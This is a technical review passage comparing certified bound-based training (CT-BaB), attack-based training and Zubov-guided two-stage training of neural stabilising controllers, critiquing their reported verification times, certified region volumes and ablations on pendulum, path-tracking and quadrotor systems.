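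This term uses random states in place of the candidate states of Yang and colleagues, which came from a level set of the LQR controller's Lyapunov function. Random states don't require that function, but they also don't indicate which states are easiest to stabilise, so the bounds have to determine the region's shape.

Fixing ρ at 1 also prevents V and ρ from shrinking together, which would weaken penalties on weights. If V alone shrinks, more states fall inside the sublevel set and have to satisfy the decrease condition.

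### From training boxes to the final proof

In the first version, the verifier discarded the training boxes and started over from B, so it had to repeat the search for hard states on which training had already spent thousands of steps. In the 2026 version, Shi and colleagues give the boxes to the verifier, which starts its own branch-and-bound from them and verifies most of them immediately.

The verifier bounds every box again with the final weights, because many of the boxes were last bounded when the weights were different. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the bounds computed during training. The training boxes only have to cover B, which is guaranteed because each split replaces a box with its two halves.

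The boxes remain useful if the designer lowers ρ, because a proof for one threshold covers every lower one.

CT-BaB never merges boxes, so the verifier does some unnecessary work. If a poor controller early in training caused a box to be cut into 50 pieces, the verifier still checks all 50, even if two would be enough for the final controller. The extra work matters little when the GPU can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, but it would matter more in a system where training splits almost every box.

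### Small boxes and the paradox of certified training

CT-BaB trains on linear bounds, although training on these has usually produced worse image classifiers than training on interval bounds. There are good reasons to think that small boxes reduce this problem, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Smaller boxes reduce the jumps that linear bounds make as the weights change. In the earlier example, the output was ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x between −1 and 1, and CROWN's lower bound dropped from 1 to 0 as w crossed zero. If x lies between −r and r instead, the bound drops from 1 to 1 − r, so halving the width of the box halves the jump.

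Jumps also affect fewer boxes, since they come from neurons that can switch on or off within a box. In the controller's first layer, each neuron switches along a straight line in the pendulum's plane of angles and speeds. A line can cross at most 479 cells of a 240 × 240 grid, less than 1% of the total. In the other boxes, the neuron is always on or always off and its bounds are exact. For neurons in later layers, the affected boxes are harder to count because IBP exaggerates the neurons' ranges. The loss also averages over 30,000 boxes whose bounds jump at different values of the weights, so it changes more smoothly than any one bound.

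The image results in the comparison by Mao and colleagues fit this explanation. CROWN-IBP certified slightly more images than IBP at ε = 2/255 but fewer at ε = 8/255, where the larger boxes made linear bounds less suitable for training.

The argument is much weaker for the quadrotor, at least early in training. Its first grid has only three segments along each position coordinate, so a switching surface in six dimensions can cross a large share of the boxes. Small boxes may not help near the equilibrium either. If a kink runs through the equilibrium, the jumps shrink in proportion to the box size, while the slack for a quadratic V shrinks with the square of the distance to the equilibrium. Splitting also doesn't simplify the formula connecting the weights to the bound in boxes where neurons still switch.

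A direct test of whether the paradox persists for small boxes would train the same controllers with IBP, CROWN-IBP and full CROWN, each at several box sizes. The ablation in the first version varied only how the boxes were split, not the type of bound. Even if the paradox does persist, CT-BaB avoids part of it by using IBP inside the networks.

### What training anticipates of the verifier

At their core, CT-BaB and alpha-beta-CROWN both compute linear bounds over boxes, halve the boxes that fail, and search for violations with PGD. Training therefore optimizes a controller to be easy to verify with roughly the procedure that will later be used on it. Training and verification match more closely here than in the image work, where networks trained on IBP bounds were often verified with a very different method.

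The verifier has several other tools that CT-BaB leaves out of training. The simplest is to tune the slope of the line below each ReLU. Consider

ReLU(x) − 0.5x, for x between −1 and 1

whose true minimum is 0. CROWN's usual rule sets the slope of the lower line to 0 or 1, and either choice gives a bound of −0.5. A slope of 0.5 gives exactly 0. A verifier that tunes the slope proves this formula nonnegative at once, while training with the fixed rule sees a shortfall of 0.5 and tries to change the weights.

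Splitting the input can make up for this. Cutting the box at zero makes the ReLU linear on each half, so the fixed rule gives the exact minimum on both. CT-BaB thus gets the same result from two boxes that the verifier gets from one box with a better slope. Tuning the slopes in training would take several extra bound computations per box at every step. In two dimensions, it is probably better to use that computation on more boxes, but this may change as the number of dimensions grows.

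Training also omits activation splits, which the verifier can apply to ReLUs and to other operations such as sine. Li and colleagues note that these splits can complete a proof without splitting the input. The verifier's remaining tools include the box trimming mentioned earlier and cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation.

Leaving these tools out keeps training fast but makes it stricter than necessary. Image classifiers lost accuracy when training tightened their bounds beyond what the final verifier needed. For controllers, the equivalent loss would be a smaller certified region. The effect should be mild for systems with few dimensions, where the verifier relies mainly on CROWN and input splitting.

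Omitting activation splits matters more for larger systems. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the input becomes less efficient as the number of dimensions grows, and they suggest splitting on activations during training as future work. This would require a different kind of dataset. The program can store boxes in the state space and return to them later because they stay the same during training, but the set of states for which a neuron is on changes with every gradient step.

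## 2024 to 2026: What the comparison of bound training with attack-based training shows

CT-BaB's controllers are much faster to verify than the attack-trained controllers of Yang and colleagues and have larger certified regions. It is less clear that training on bounds caused these improvements, because the two methods also differ in many other ways.

The 2026 version of Shi and colleagues' paper compares the times on five control problems. "Attacks" means Yang and colleagues' method, and "bounds" means CT-BaB.

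| System | Training, attacks | Training, bounds | Verification, attacks | Verification, bounds | Total, attacks | Total, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 min | 1.7 min | 33 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 7.3 min | 11.8 min | 94 s | 5.3 s | 8.8 min | 11.9 min |
| Path tracking | 12.4 min | 3.3 min | 39 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 min | 3.4 min |
| Quadrotor | 8.1 min | 1.5 h | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.24 h | 1.51 h |
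| Quadrotor, output feedback | 7.5 min | 2.0 h | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 9.02 h | 2.8 h |

For the six-dimensional quadrotor, verification is about 80 times faster and the certified region is 16 times larger. For the eight-dimensional quadrotor with output feedback, verification is 11 times faster and the region is 164 times larger.

### Total time

On the six-dimensional quadrotor, CT-BaB saves about an hour of verification but adds almost an hour and a half of training, so it is slightly slower overall. It is also slower on the pendulum with output feedback. On the eight-dimensional quadrotor, verification used to take so long that CT-BaB saves much more time there than the two hours it adds to training.

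These totals assume that the designer trains once and verifies once, but the search for the largest provable threshold ρ takes several verifier runs. If every run takes as long as the one in the table, n runs on the six-dimensional quadrotor bring the totals to

attacks: 0.14 + 1.1·n hours

bounds: 1.5 + 0.014·n hours

With two runs, CT-BaB is already faster, taking 1.5 hours against 2.3 for attack-based training. The earlier bisection example, with two runs to bracket the threshold and seven to narrow it down, would take 10 hours after attack-based training and 1.6 hours after CT-BaB. Actual run times vary because a failed run may end early with a counterexample or continue until the time limit.

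Repeated training has the opposite effect. Ten training runs on this quadrotor take 1.4 hours with attacks and 15 hours with bounds. Some repetition is likely because CT-BaB's target for the region's size needs tuning on each system. Attack-based training also requires tuning several loss weights and picking candidate states by hand. The table excludes this tuning for both methods.

### The size of the certified regions

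In high dimensions, a modest stretch in each direction can produce a large ratio of volumes. For example, stretching a region by a factor of 1.9 in each of eight directions multiplies its volume by about 164. The table below gives the stretch per dimension for each system. The figures for the pendulum and path tracking come from the 2024 version of the paper, in which Shi and colleagues tested both systems with a loose and a strict limit on the controller's output.

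| System | Volume, attacks | Volume, bounds | Ratio | Ratio per dimension | Share of the box, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, generous limit | 239 | 495 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 86% |
| Pendulum, strict limit | 187 | 275 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 48% |
| Path tracking, generous limit | 18.3 | 21.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 60% |
| Path tracking, strict limit | 10.5 | 11.5 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 32% |
| Quadrotor | 3.29 | 54.4 | 16.5 | 1.6 | 2.0% |
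| Quadrotor, output feedback | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 164 | 1.9 | 0.11% |

A factor of 1.9 is still a real gain. Roughly speaking, the proof now covers drones that start almost twice as far from the target in every coordinate, including the error in the estimated state.

The share for the six-dimensional quadrotor is based on a tilt range of π/2 in each direction, as Yang and colleagues specify. The 2026 version of the CT-BaB paper prints π instead, which would halve the share to 1.0%.

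The volumes are estimates. Shi and colleagues lay a grid of points over the region of interest and count those inside the sublevel set. All the pendulum areas are whole multiples of 1.44, or 1/400 of the region, which suggests a grid of only 20 by 20 points. Such a grid could be off by a few per cent, which matters for path tracking but not for a ratio of 16. For the quadrotors, a grid isn't even necessary. V is quadratic there, V(x) = xᵀPx, so the sublevel set is an ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid lies inside the box, its volume in d dimensions is exactly

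c_d · ρ^(d/2) / √(det P)

where c₆ = 5.17 and c₈ = 4.06.

The same geometry shows that the training target for the quadrotors was too high. The target in CT-BaB's region term was 10% of the box, but the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a box fills only 8.1% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight. To reach 10%, the ellipsoid would have to extend past the sides of the box. The stability condition allows this only if no state in the region leaves the box at the next step, but a drone at the edge of the box and moving outwards would leave it.

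The certified regions look better when compared with the largest ellipsoid that fits. The six-dimensional region has about a quarter of that ellipsoid's volume, and the eight-dimensional region has about 7%.

The region term probably stayed on throughout training because its target was out of reach. The corresponding term in Yang and colleagues' method switches off once their candidate states are inside the region, so some of the difference in volume may come from how strongly each training loss rewarded a large region rather than from the bounds.

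### The effect of reusing the training boxes

In the 2026 version, Shi and colleagues timed the verifier both with and without the boxes from training:

| System | Attack-trained controller | CT-BaB, starting afresh | CT-BaB, with the training boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h |

On the smaller quadrotor, the CT-BaB controller is much faster to verify than the attack-trained one, with or without the reused boxes. On the larger quadrotor, the reported speed-up depends on the reused boxes, and without them the CT-BaB controller takes longer to verify.

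Reusing the boxes from training is a legitimate part of the method, and the paper's abstract mentions it. But the time this saves isn't evidence that training has made the bounds tighter. The verifier saves time because part of the two hours of training already went into working out where to cut the boxes.

The number of boxes indicates how much work this is. Training on the six-dimensional quadrotor ended with 29 million boxes. For the eight-dimensional one, the verifier went through 2.7 billion boxes even with the head start. Without the head start, it needed more than 40 billion, assuming it worked at the same speed.

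The quality of the cuts may explain this difference. The verifier normally chooses cuts by a quick rule, whereas CT-BaB tries every dimension, and in eight dimensions a series of poor cuts can greatly increase the number of boxes. An easy test would be to freeze the attack-trained controller's weights, run CT-BaB's splitting procedure on it for two hours and give the resulting boxes to the verifier. If the proof then took much less than 8.9 hours, part of the speed-up would come from better cuts and not from how the controller was trained.

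The comparison is also unfair to CT-BaB because its proofs cover much larger regions. A fairer test would lower CT-BaB's ρ until both regions had the same volume. If the ellipsoids lie inside the box, their volume is proportional to ρ^(d/2), so ρ would fall to 39% of its value for the six-dimensional quadrotor and to 28% for the eight-dimensional one. The verifier could then dismiss many more boxes as lying outside the sublevel set, although those around the equilibrium would be as hard to verify as before. CT-BaB might then verify faster than the baseline even without the reused boxes. Shi and colleagues don't report such a test.

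### How the results changed between versions

The speed-up on the six-dimensional quadrotor has grown from about 6 times to about 80 times since the first version of the paper, while the time for the attack-trained controller has stayed at 1.1 hours.

| Version | Verification, bounds | Speed-up over 1.1 h | Certified volume | Training boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 11.5 min | 5.7 | 54.39 | 34 million |
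| June 2026, starting afresh | 144 s | 27 | 54.39 | 29 million |
| June 2026, with the training boxes | 49 s | 81 | 54.39 | 29 million |

Reusing the boxes explains only the last step, from 144 to 49 seconds. Something else made verification almost five times faster between the versions. Changes to the training, such as reducing the margin ε in the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001, may have helped. The verifier also improved over those years, and the hardware may have changed. In 2024, Shi and colleagues verified on an RTX A6000, as Yang and colleagues had, but they don't name the hardware for the 2026 results.

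The pendulum results suggest that much of the gain did not come from training. In the 2024 version, verification took 32 seconds for CT-BaB and 33 for the attack-trained controller. Shi and colleagues explained that starting the verifier took up much of the time on such easy problems. In the 2026 version, CT-BaB took 1.8 seconds. Neither better training nor reused boxes can shorten the start-up, so the software, the hardware or the timing method must have changed.

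The verification times for the attack-trained controllers don't reflect any such change, because all five are the same as in the original paper by Yang and colleagues. Shi and colleagues reran the older training code to measure its training time, but they seem to have copied the verification times. If the baseline's proofs also ran five times faster today, they would take about 13 minutes for the smaller quadrotor and 1.8 hours for the larger one, and CT-BaB's advantage would shrink to factors of about 16 and 2. This is a rough guess, and running the current verifier on the old controllers would give the actual times.

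The identical volumes are also odd, because two training runs that end with different numbers of boxes are unlikely to certify the same volume to four digits. The 2026 volume may be left over from the older controller, or the newer verification may have reused that controller.

Other publications still give the older speed-up. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2026 version of CT-BaB, say in their May 2026 tutorial that certified training makes the quadrotor's controller five times faster to verify. Shi and colleagues give the same figure in an abstract presented at NeurIPS in 2025. This figure may be outdated as a description of the whole method, but it is the better estimate of what CT-BaB's training achieved on this system, because both proofs ran on the same GPU model and neither started from training boxes.

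### What else differs between the two methods

Even the fivefold speed-up belongs to CT-BaB as a whole, and the bound term is only one part of it.

| | Attack-based training | CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|
| Certified bounds in the loss | none | average over all boxes |
| Attacks | from random states in the region | one in every box |
| Term for a large region | candidate states chosen with LQR | random states and a target share |
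| Starting point | LQR controller | random weights |
| Region during training | grows from a small box | full size throughout |
| Threshold ρ | computed from V on the boundary | fixed at 1 |
| Penalty on the weights | L1 | none |
| Training time, six-dimensional quadrotor | 8.1 min | 1.5 h |

Apart from the bounds, the attacks may matter most for whether the proof succeeds. CT-BaB's attacks cover the whole region and are denser in the hard parts, where training adds boxes. Attacks that start from random states can leave gaps, especially in six or eight dimensions. A designer could attack every box without training on any bounds.

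The different starting points probably don't favour CT-BaB, because an LQR controller already works near the equilibrium, while a network with random weights has to learn everything. However, starting from LQR could keep the networks close to a solution with a small region of attraction.

CT-BaB also trains 11 times longer on the smaller quadrotor and 16 times longer on the larger one. Running the attack-based method for longer might not help much. Yang and colleagues found that training on the output-feedback quadrotor quickly reached the point where attacks no longer found violations. The violation loss is then zero, and extra time is useful only if the designer asks for a larger region. But with 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, a designer could move the candidate states outwards many times.

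The effect of the L1 penalty is harder to judge because CT-BaB does well without it. Training on the bounds may serve the same purpose better, or the penalty may never have helped much.

The systems themselves may differ slightly. For the output-feedback quadrotor, Yang and colleagues describe a range sensor with six beams, while Shi and colleagues use four. Each beam adds a cosine, a division and a clipping operation to the formula the verifier must bound, so fewer beams should make the proof easier. But the original experiments may also have used four beams, since Shi and colleagues say they follow the earlier settings, and they follow the earlier code where its networks differ from those in the paper.

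This resembles the situation with image classifiers before Mao and colleagues retuned the methods and compared them under equal conditions. Nobody has done the same for attack-based training of controllers. Shi, Hsieh and Huan Zhang had worked on the attack-based method, so they presumably knew how to run it, but they didn't retune it for this comparison.

The results also seem to come from one controller per system. Shi and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, so the spread of volumes and verification times and the share of runs that fail are unknown. Li, Zhong and colleagues did later compare success rates in *Two‑Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*.

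### What the ablation shows

The only experiment that removes parts of CT-BaB is the one mentioned earlier, in which Shi and colleagues simplified how training cuts the quadrotor's boxes, and it appears only in the 2024 version. The fourth column of its results table leaves out the boxes that provably lie outside the sublevel set, where the condition holds trivially.

| Version | Boxes | Verified by CROWN, all boxes | Verified by CROWN, remaining boxes | Volume of the sublevel set |
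|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-BaB | 34 million | 88% | 87% | 54.39 |
| Fixed fine grid | 65 million | 99.95% | 38% | 0.08 |
| Always cut the longest side | 20 million | 90% | 56% | 0.0095 |

The fixed grid looks excellent in the third column only because its sublevel set had almost vanished, so nearly all the boxes lay outside it. Most of its bounds failed in the few remaining boxes, which were the ones that mattered.

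All three versions train on certified bounds, but two of them ended up with sublevel sets far smaller than the 3.29 that attack-based training certifies. Training on bounds can therefore give worse results than attack-based training when the boxes are badly chosen, which fits the earlier argument that loose bounds can shrink the region. The choice of cut alone accounted for the difference between a volume of 0.0095 and one of 54.39, at least in these single runs.

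But every version in the ablation was trained with the bounds in its loss, so the ablation doesn't show that CT-BaB needs them. Good boxes with an attack in each might be enough.

The share of boxes that CROWN verifies at the end of training doesn't settle this either, because bounds on tiny boxes tend to be tight for any controller. In the full method, the share was 88% for the quadrotor, at least 95% for path tracking and 100% for the pendulum. The natural comparison is to compute the attack-trained controller's bounds on the same boxes. At the verifier's speed on the larger quadrotor, this would take less than a minute for 34 million boxes. If CROWN verified only half of the boxes that matter for that controller, that would be direct evidence that CT-BaB's training tightens the bounds. The result would still need careful interpretation, because CT-BaB's boxes are smallest where its own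 controller had trouble.

### An experiment that would isolate the bounds

The cleanest test would compare CT-BaB with and without the bound term's effect on the weights, keeping everything else the same, including the splitting procedure, attacks, region term and random starting weights. The version without that effect would still compute the bounds and use them to choose which boxes to split and where, but would leave them out of the gradient.

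The experimenter would have to retune the attack weight, though, because it is only a thousandth of the weight on the region term. Without the bound term, the region term would dominate the attack loss, and training would produce a large region full of violations. Both versions would need the same number of tuning attempts. Averaging the attack loss over all boxes, instead of taking only the worst one, would also make it a closer substitute for the bound term.

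Several weights on the bounds would also be worth trying, from zero up to the current one. The best weight could lie in between, as it did for image classifiers.

A third version could start from the method of Yang and colleagues and use CT-BaB's training time and region term. This would show whether attack-based training can reach the larger volumes without boxes.

Each version needs several random seeds. Five runs of each of the three versions on the six-dimensional quadrotor, at 1.5 hours per run, take less than a day on one GPU, not counting the tuning. The experimenter should verify all the final controllers with the same verifier and hardware, once with the training boxes and once without. The third version has no boxes of its own, so CT-BaB's splitting procedure would have to make some for the finished controller. The experimenter should report the verification time for a series of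 thresholds ρ, rather than one time per controller, so that readers can compare the versions at equal volume.

If the version without bound gradients certified equally large regions in the same time, CT-BaB's success would be due to its boxes, attacks and region term. Designers could then skip differentiating the bounds and compute them only when deciding where to cut. If its regions were as large but took much longer to verify, training on bounds would be speeding up verification as intended, and designers would have to weigh the time saved against the extra training. The bounds could also affect the volume of the region, for example by revealing violations that the attacks miss. I would guess the second outcome for the six-dimensional quadrotor, since the 2024 controller was almost six times faster to verify on a much larger region, without any reused boxes. For the eight-dimensional one,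 the published results don't support a guess either way.

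## 2025 to 2026: Better training states instead of bounds

Yang and colleagues train on states from a box that the designer fixes in advance, and their gradient searches can miss violations in parts of it. Two later papers choose the training states more carefully and still leave certified bounds out of the loss. One reports regions of attraction up to 150,000 times larger than CT-BaB's, though much of that increase comes from the size of the box.

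In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025), Li and colleagues work in continuous time. Let F(x) be the velocity of the closed loop in state x. The rate at which V changes is its gradient ∇V, which has one slope per coordinate, multiplied by this velocity. V therefore falls along every trajectory if

∇V(x)·F(x) < 0

everywhere in the region except at the equilibrium.

### Zubov's equation

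A Lyapunov function proves that some set lies inside the region of attraction, but it doesn't show how much of the region is missing. Vladimir Zubov found a stricter condition that does. Let W be a function that is zero at the equilibrium, lies strictly between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a set A, and tends to 1 at the edge of A. Suppose that for every x in A

∇W(x)·F(x) = −Ψ(x)·(1 − W(x))

where Ψ is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Then A is exactly the region of attraction.

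With the equilibrium at the origin, one such function is

W(x) = tanh( a · ∫ ‖x(t)‖^p dt )

where a and p are positive constants and the integral runs along the whole trajectory that starts at x. It adds up the distance from the equilibrium, raised to the power p. If the trajectory settles quickly enough, the total is finite and W is below 1. If the trajectory never settles, the total is infinite and W is 1.

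Take a single state with velocity −x + x³. Between −1 and 1 the state shrinks to zero, and beyond that it runs off to infinity. With a = 1 and p = 2, the integral is −½·ln(1 − x²), and the formula becomes

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²)

W reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1. The Lyapunov function V = 3x² decreases along trajectories on the same interval, but its value at the edge, 3, doesn't indicate that the region ends there, so a designer has to search for the threshold. For W the threshold is always 1, and the set where W ≤ 0.95 already extends to |x| = 0.987.

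### Sampling both sides of a growing region

Li and colleagues train V to resemble W, using a final sigmoid to keep V between 0 and 1. The states where V is below a threshold c then serve as a running estimate of the region of attraction. c is usually 0.95, or about 0.9 in higher dimensions, where the network fits Zubov's equation less well.

The estimate determines where to train. If all the training states lie outside the region, the sublevel set may collapse towards the equilibrium. If they all lie inside, training gets no signal to enlarge the region. Random sampling doesn't give a balanced mix in high dimensions. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, the final region fills about 1/640 of the final training box, so nearly all random states would lie outside. Li and colleagues therefore use PGD to move one batch of states into the set where V ≤ c and another batch towards V = 1.

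The training box starts small and grows. At regular intervals, the program simulates trajectories from inside the current estimate, keeps those that converge, and sets the box to contain every state they pass through. It then enlarges the box by a fixed factor, because trajectories that head straight for the equilibrium would never extend it. The quadrotor's box began at 0.4 times the size earlier methods used in each direction. By the end, it had grown from 0.3 to 12 metres to either side, and its spin limit had risen from 1.2 to 88.8 radians per second, or 14 turns a second.

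The loss at this stage has five parts:

- the squared error in Zubov's equation;
- the squared difference between V(x) and a target value from a short simulation;
- the rate ∇V·F with V held fixed, which trains the controller to steer down the slope of V;
- a penalty that pushes V towards 1 on the edge of a box twice the current size;
- a penalty on V at the equilibrium, which should be close to zero.

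The target value comes from splitting the integral at a time T:

W(x) = tanh( a · ∫₀ᵀ ‖x(t)‖^p dt + artanh W(x(T)) )

The program simulates each trajectory only up to T, because simulating every one until it converged would take far longer. It uses its own V to estimate the rest, much as reinforcement learning estimates future rewards. About 50 one-millisecond steps are often enough.

### Removing the remaining violations

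This stage produces a controller that stabilises almost every state in the estimated region, but small violations of the Lyapunov condition remain. The repair stage that follows is ordinary counterexample training. V need not be exactly zero at the equilibrium here, so the condition must fail somewhere nearby, and Li and colleagues require it only where V lies between a low threshold c₁ and a high one c₂. PGD looks for violations by maximising

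min{ ∇V(x)·F(x), V(x) − c₁, c₂ − V(x) }

which is positive only if V fails to fall at a state between the thresholds. Unlike the violation loss of Yang and colleagues, this quantity generally has a slope at states that satisfy the condition, so the search can start from them. In the example that Li and colleagues give with their code, each round attacks from 60,000 points with 300 steps, and training ends after 100 rounds in a row without a violation. The designer has to adjust both thresholds to each trained model. An extra penalty keeps V from changing much while training removes the violations.

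An ablation on the cart-pole and the six-dimensional quadrotor shows that the method needs both stages. No run produced a controller that passed even a simulation test when random states replaced the guided samples. The repair stage alone, presumably starting from random weights, did no better. The Zubov stage alone produced controllers that always converged in simulation, but attacks still found violations of the Lyapunov condition. With both stages, every run passed the attacks. Yang and colleagues used counterexamples to train a provably stable quadrotor controller starting from LQR, so counterexample training seems to need a good starting point, but not specifically one from the Zubov stage.

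Training on better states takes longer than CT-BaB's training on bounds. Training for the quadrotor took 4.9 hours on a V100 GPU, including 3.3 hours for the repair stage. CT-BaB took 1.5 hours, though on a smaller box of states and different hardware.

### The proof in continuous time

The final proof requires alpha-beta-CROWN to bound ∇V·F over each box. By the chain rule, ∇V is a product of the network's weight matrices and the derivatives of its activation functions. For sigmoid and tanh, these derivatives are bell-shaped curves. The verifier could already bound them in pieces, for example by treating the derivative of the sigmoid σ as the product of σ and 1 − σ, but the resulting bounds were loose. For an input between −1 and 1, the usual linear upper bound on that product rises to 0.41, although the derivative never exceeds 0.25. Li and colleagues instead place lines directly above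 and below the bell curve. The curve bends downwards on this interval, so the tangent at the midpoint is a valid upper bound of exactly 0.25.

The verifier also has to show that the velocity points inwards wherever V ≤ c₂ on the edge of the box. As with the two thresholds in the background section, the proof shows convergence only to the inner set, where V ≤ c₁. This set makes up less than 0.1% of the region in the systems that Li and colleagues measured.

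They also avoid the repeated runs that bisection needs. While the verifier splits boxes, it attacks the box with the worst bound. If it finds a violation where V is close to c₂, it lowers c₂ to just below that value. If V is close to c₁, it raises c₁. Boxes that have already passed stay verified, since the condition now has to hold on a smaller set. The same method should work for the threshold ρ in discrete time, but it doesn't help with loose bounds. If a box fails its bound but contains no violation, the thresholds don't change and the verifier has to keep splitting.

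| System | State variables | dReal | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 10.9 h | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum, generous limit | 2 | 25 min | 3.6 s |
| Path tracking, generous limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no result | 21 h |
| Quadrotor, partial proof | 6 | no result | 29 h |

On the two-dimensional systems, alpha-beta-CROWN is 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, the solver that Chang and colleagues used. In four dimensions, it takes almost a day. For the quadrotor, Li and colleagues verified only the thin band where V is between 0.2 and 0.21. This proves that a drone starting with V ≤ 0.2 never leaves that set, but not that it reaches its target.

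They attribute the loose bounds to the products of ∇V and the velocity, which linear functions approximate poorly. The older quadrotor proofs were in discrete time and had no such products, but they also covered a far smaller region. The verification times therefore don't show how much harder the two-stage controllers are to verify than CT-BaB's. On a 12-dimensional quadrotor, longer attacks often still found violations after extended repair. More than a million simulated trajectories all converged, which suggests that at most about three in a million starting states in the sampled region fail, but a proof requires that none fail.

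### Volumes and success rates

Li and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. The figures below are from the June 2025 version of their paper. Each cell gives the average volume of the region and the number of successful runs. "Attacks" is again the method of Yang and colleagues, and "bounds" is CT-BaB. The last column gives the volume of the whole box in the original experiments with these two methods.

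| System | Attacks | Bounds | Two-stage | Original box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, generous limit | 70.6 (5 of 5) | 488 (4 of 5) | 2,947 (5 of 5) | 576 |
| Pendulum, strict limit | 217 (3 of 5) | 306 (2 of 5) | 1,169 (5 of 5) | 576 |
| Path tracking, generous limit | 24.1 (5 of 5) | 15.3 (3 of 5) | 122 (5 of 5) | 36 |
| Path tracking, strict limit | 14.9 (5 of 5) | 12.5 (5 of 5) | 73.8 (5 of 5) | 36 |
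| Cart-pole | – | 0.93 (1 of 5) | 306 (5 of 5) | – |
| Quadrotor | 2.33 (5 of 5) | 44.5 (4 of 5) | 6.6 million (5 of 5) | 2,714 |

The two-stage regions are larger than the whole boxes that the other methods started from. If the baselines kept those boxes, as their volumes suggest, even a perfect baseline could not have matched the two-stage regions. The quadrotor's ratio of 150,000 then arises because the two-stage region is about 2,400 times larger than the old box, which is 61 times larger than CT-BaB's region. A fairer test would give CT-BaB the enlarged box, although it might then fail to train. Finding a suitable box automatically is still an advantage of the two-stage method.

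The two-stage successes in two and four dimensions are formal proofs, but a success on the quadrotor means only that strong attacks found no violation. Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues had proved stability for the same type of drone, but in discrete time and on much smaller regions. A region that extends to 14 turns a second also relies on a simple drone model without air resistance, which may be inaccurate at such speeds.

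Li and colleagues give somewhat different success rates in their conference slides. For the cart-pole, the slides list 100% for the two-stage method, 20% for CT-BaB and 0% for the method of Yang and colleagues. The June 2025 version has a dash instead of the 0%. According to its caption, a dash marks a system that the baseline didn't cover and that would be hard to add, so the 0% may not be the result of five failed runs. For the quadrotor, the slides also list 0% for the method of Wu and colleagues, where the June 2025 version has a dash. The other quadrotor figures are the same in both, at 100% for the two-stage method, 80% for CT-BaB and 100% for the method of Yang and colleagues.

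CT-BaB's 20% on the cart-pole is one success in five runs, and Shi and colleagues hadn't tested it on that system. Li and colleagues don't describe how they tuned CT-BaB, but two of them, Haoyu Li and Huan Zhang, also co-wrote its 2026 version, so they presumably knew the method well. The attack-based baseline shows clearer signs of poor tuning. Its region for the pendulum is 71 under the generous torque limit and 217 under the strict one, even though any controller that respects the strict limit also respects the generous one. Shi and colleagues had measured 239 for the original model under the generous limit.

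Li and colleagues left out continuous-time baselines because those baselines contained errors they had found. Chang and colleagues' code forces the command to be zero at the equilibrium, but path tracking needs a steady steering command there. Published controllers from a more recent method by Jiarui Wang and Mahyar Fazlyab have the opposite fault. One accelerates a system that should be at rest, so the supposed equilibrium isn't an equilibrium and a proof of its stability would be meaningless.

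The repeated runs also provide evidence on whether to train on bounds. On the quadrotor, CT-BaB's average region is 19 times larger than attack-based training's, close to the ratio of 16 that Shi and colleagues reported. On path tracking, attack-based training certified larger regions on average, the reverse of what Shi and colleagues found. Across the seven systems on which Li and colleagues ran both methods, attack-based training succeeded in 30 of 35 runs and CT-BaB in 25. The difference could be chance, but these results don't suggest that training on bounds is more reliable.

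### Enumerating unsafe regions

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, October 2026) tests better coverage more directly, though for safety instead of stability. The method trains only a function H, which marks the states from which a fixed controller keeps a machine safe forever. Every state with H(x) ≤ 0 must satisfy the safety constraint, such as keeping a car clear of obstacles, and the next state must also have H ≤ 0. H doesn't have to decrease from one state to the next, and the machine doesn't have to converge.

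Their baseline is a 2025 method by Yujie Yang and co-authors, a different group from the one behind the Lyapunov work. It trains on violations that PGD finds, and when PGD stops finding any, it calls an exact mixed-integer solver. If PGD has missed a violation, the solver finds it after a slow search, and training starts again.

Clement and colleagues replace PGD with a map of the violations:

1. Draw random states and label each one according to whether it violates a condition.
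2. Train a set of decision trees on the labels. Each tree cuts the state space into boxes.
3. Keep the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating, aiming to cover a chosen share of the violating volume, such as 95%, with high confidence.
4. Draw states from these boxes, check each one exactly, and train on those that are real violations.

The program redraws the map at regular intervals. If the boxes yield too few violations, it also tests small changes to violating states it has already found. Errors in the map don't affect the guarantee, because the exact solver still has to verify the finished H. The solver works on a neural network that approximates the machine's physics, so the proof has the same weakness as the one by Dai and colleagues.

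Boxes have an advantage over PGD because each one supplies many different violations from one area. Gradient searches tend to converge on the same few local maxima, and removing a violation there may leave nearby violations in place. Clement and colleagues tuned both methods with the same automatic procedure and budget, which is unusual in this literature. The results are averages over three seeds. "Coverage" is the share of truly safe states that the certified region contains, estimated by simulation.

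| System | State variables | Coverage, PGD | Coverage, enumeration | Total time, PGD | Total time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 1.6 h | 21 min |
| Model race car | 4 | no proof | 61.6% | timed out | 29 min |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 2.3 h | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 2.2 h | 29 min |

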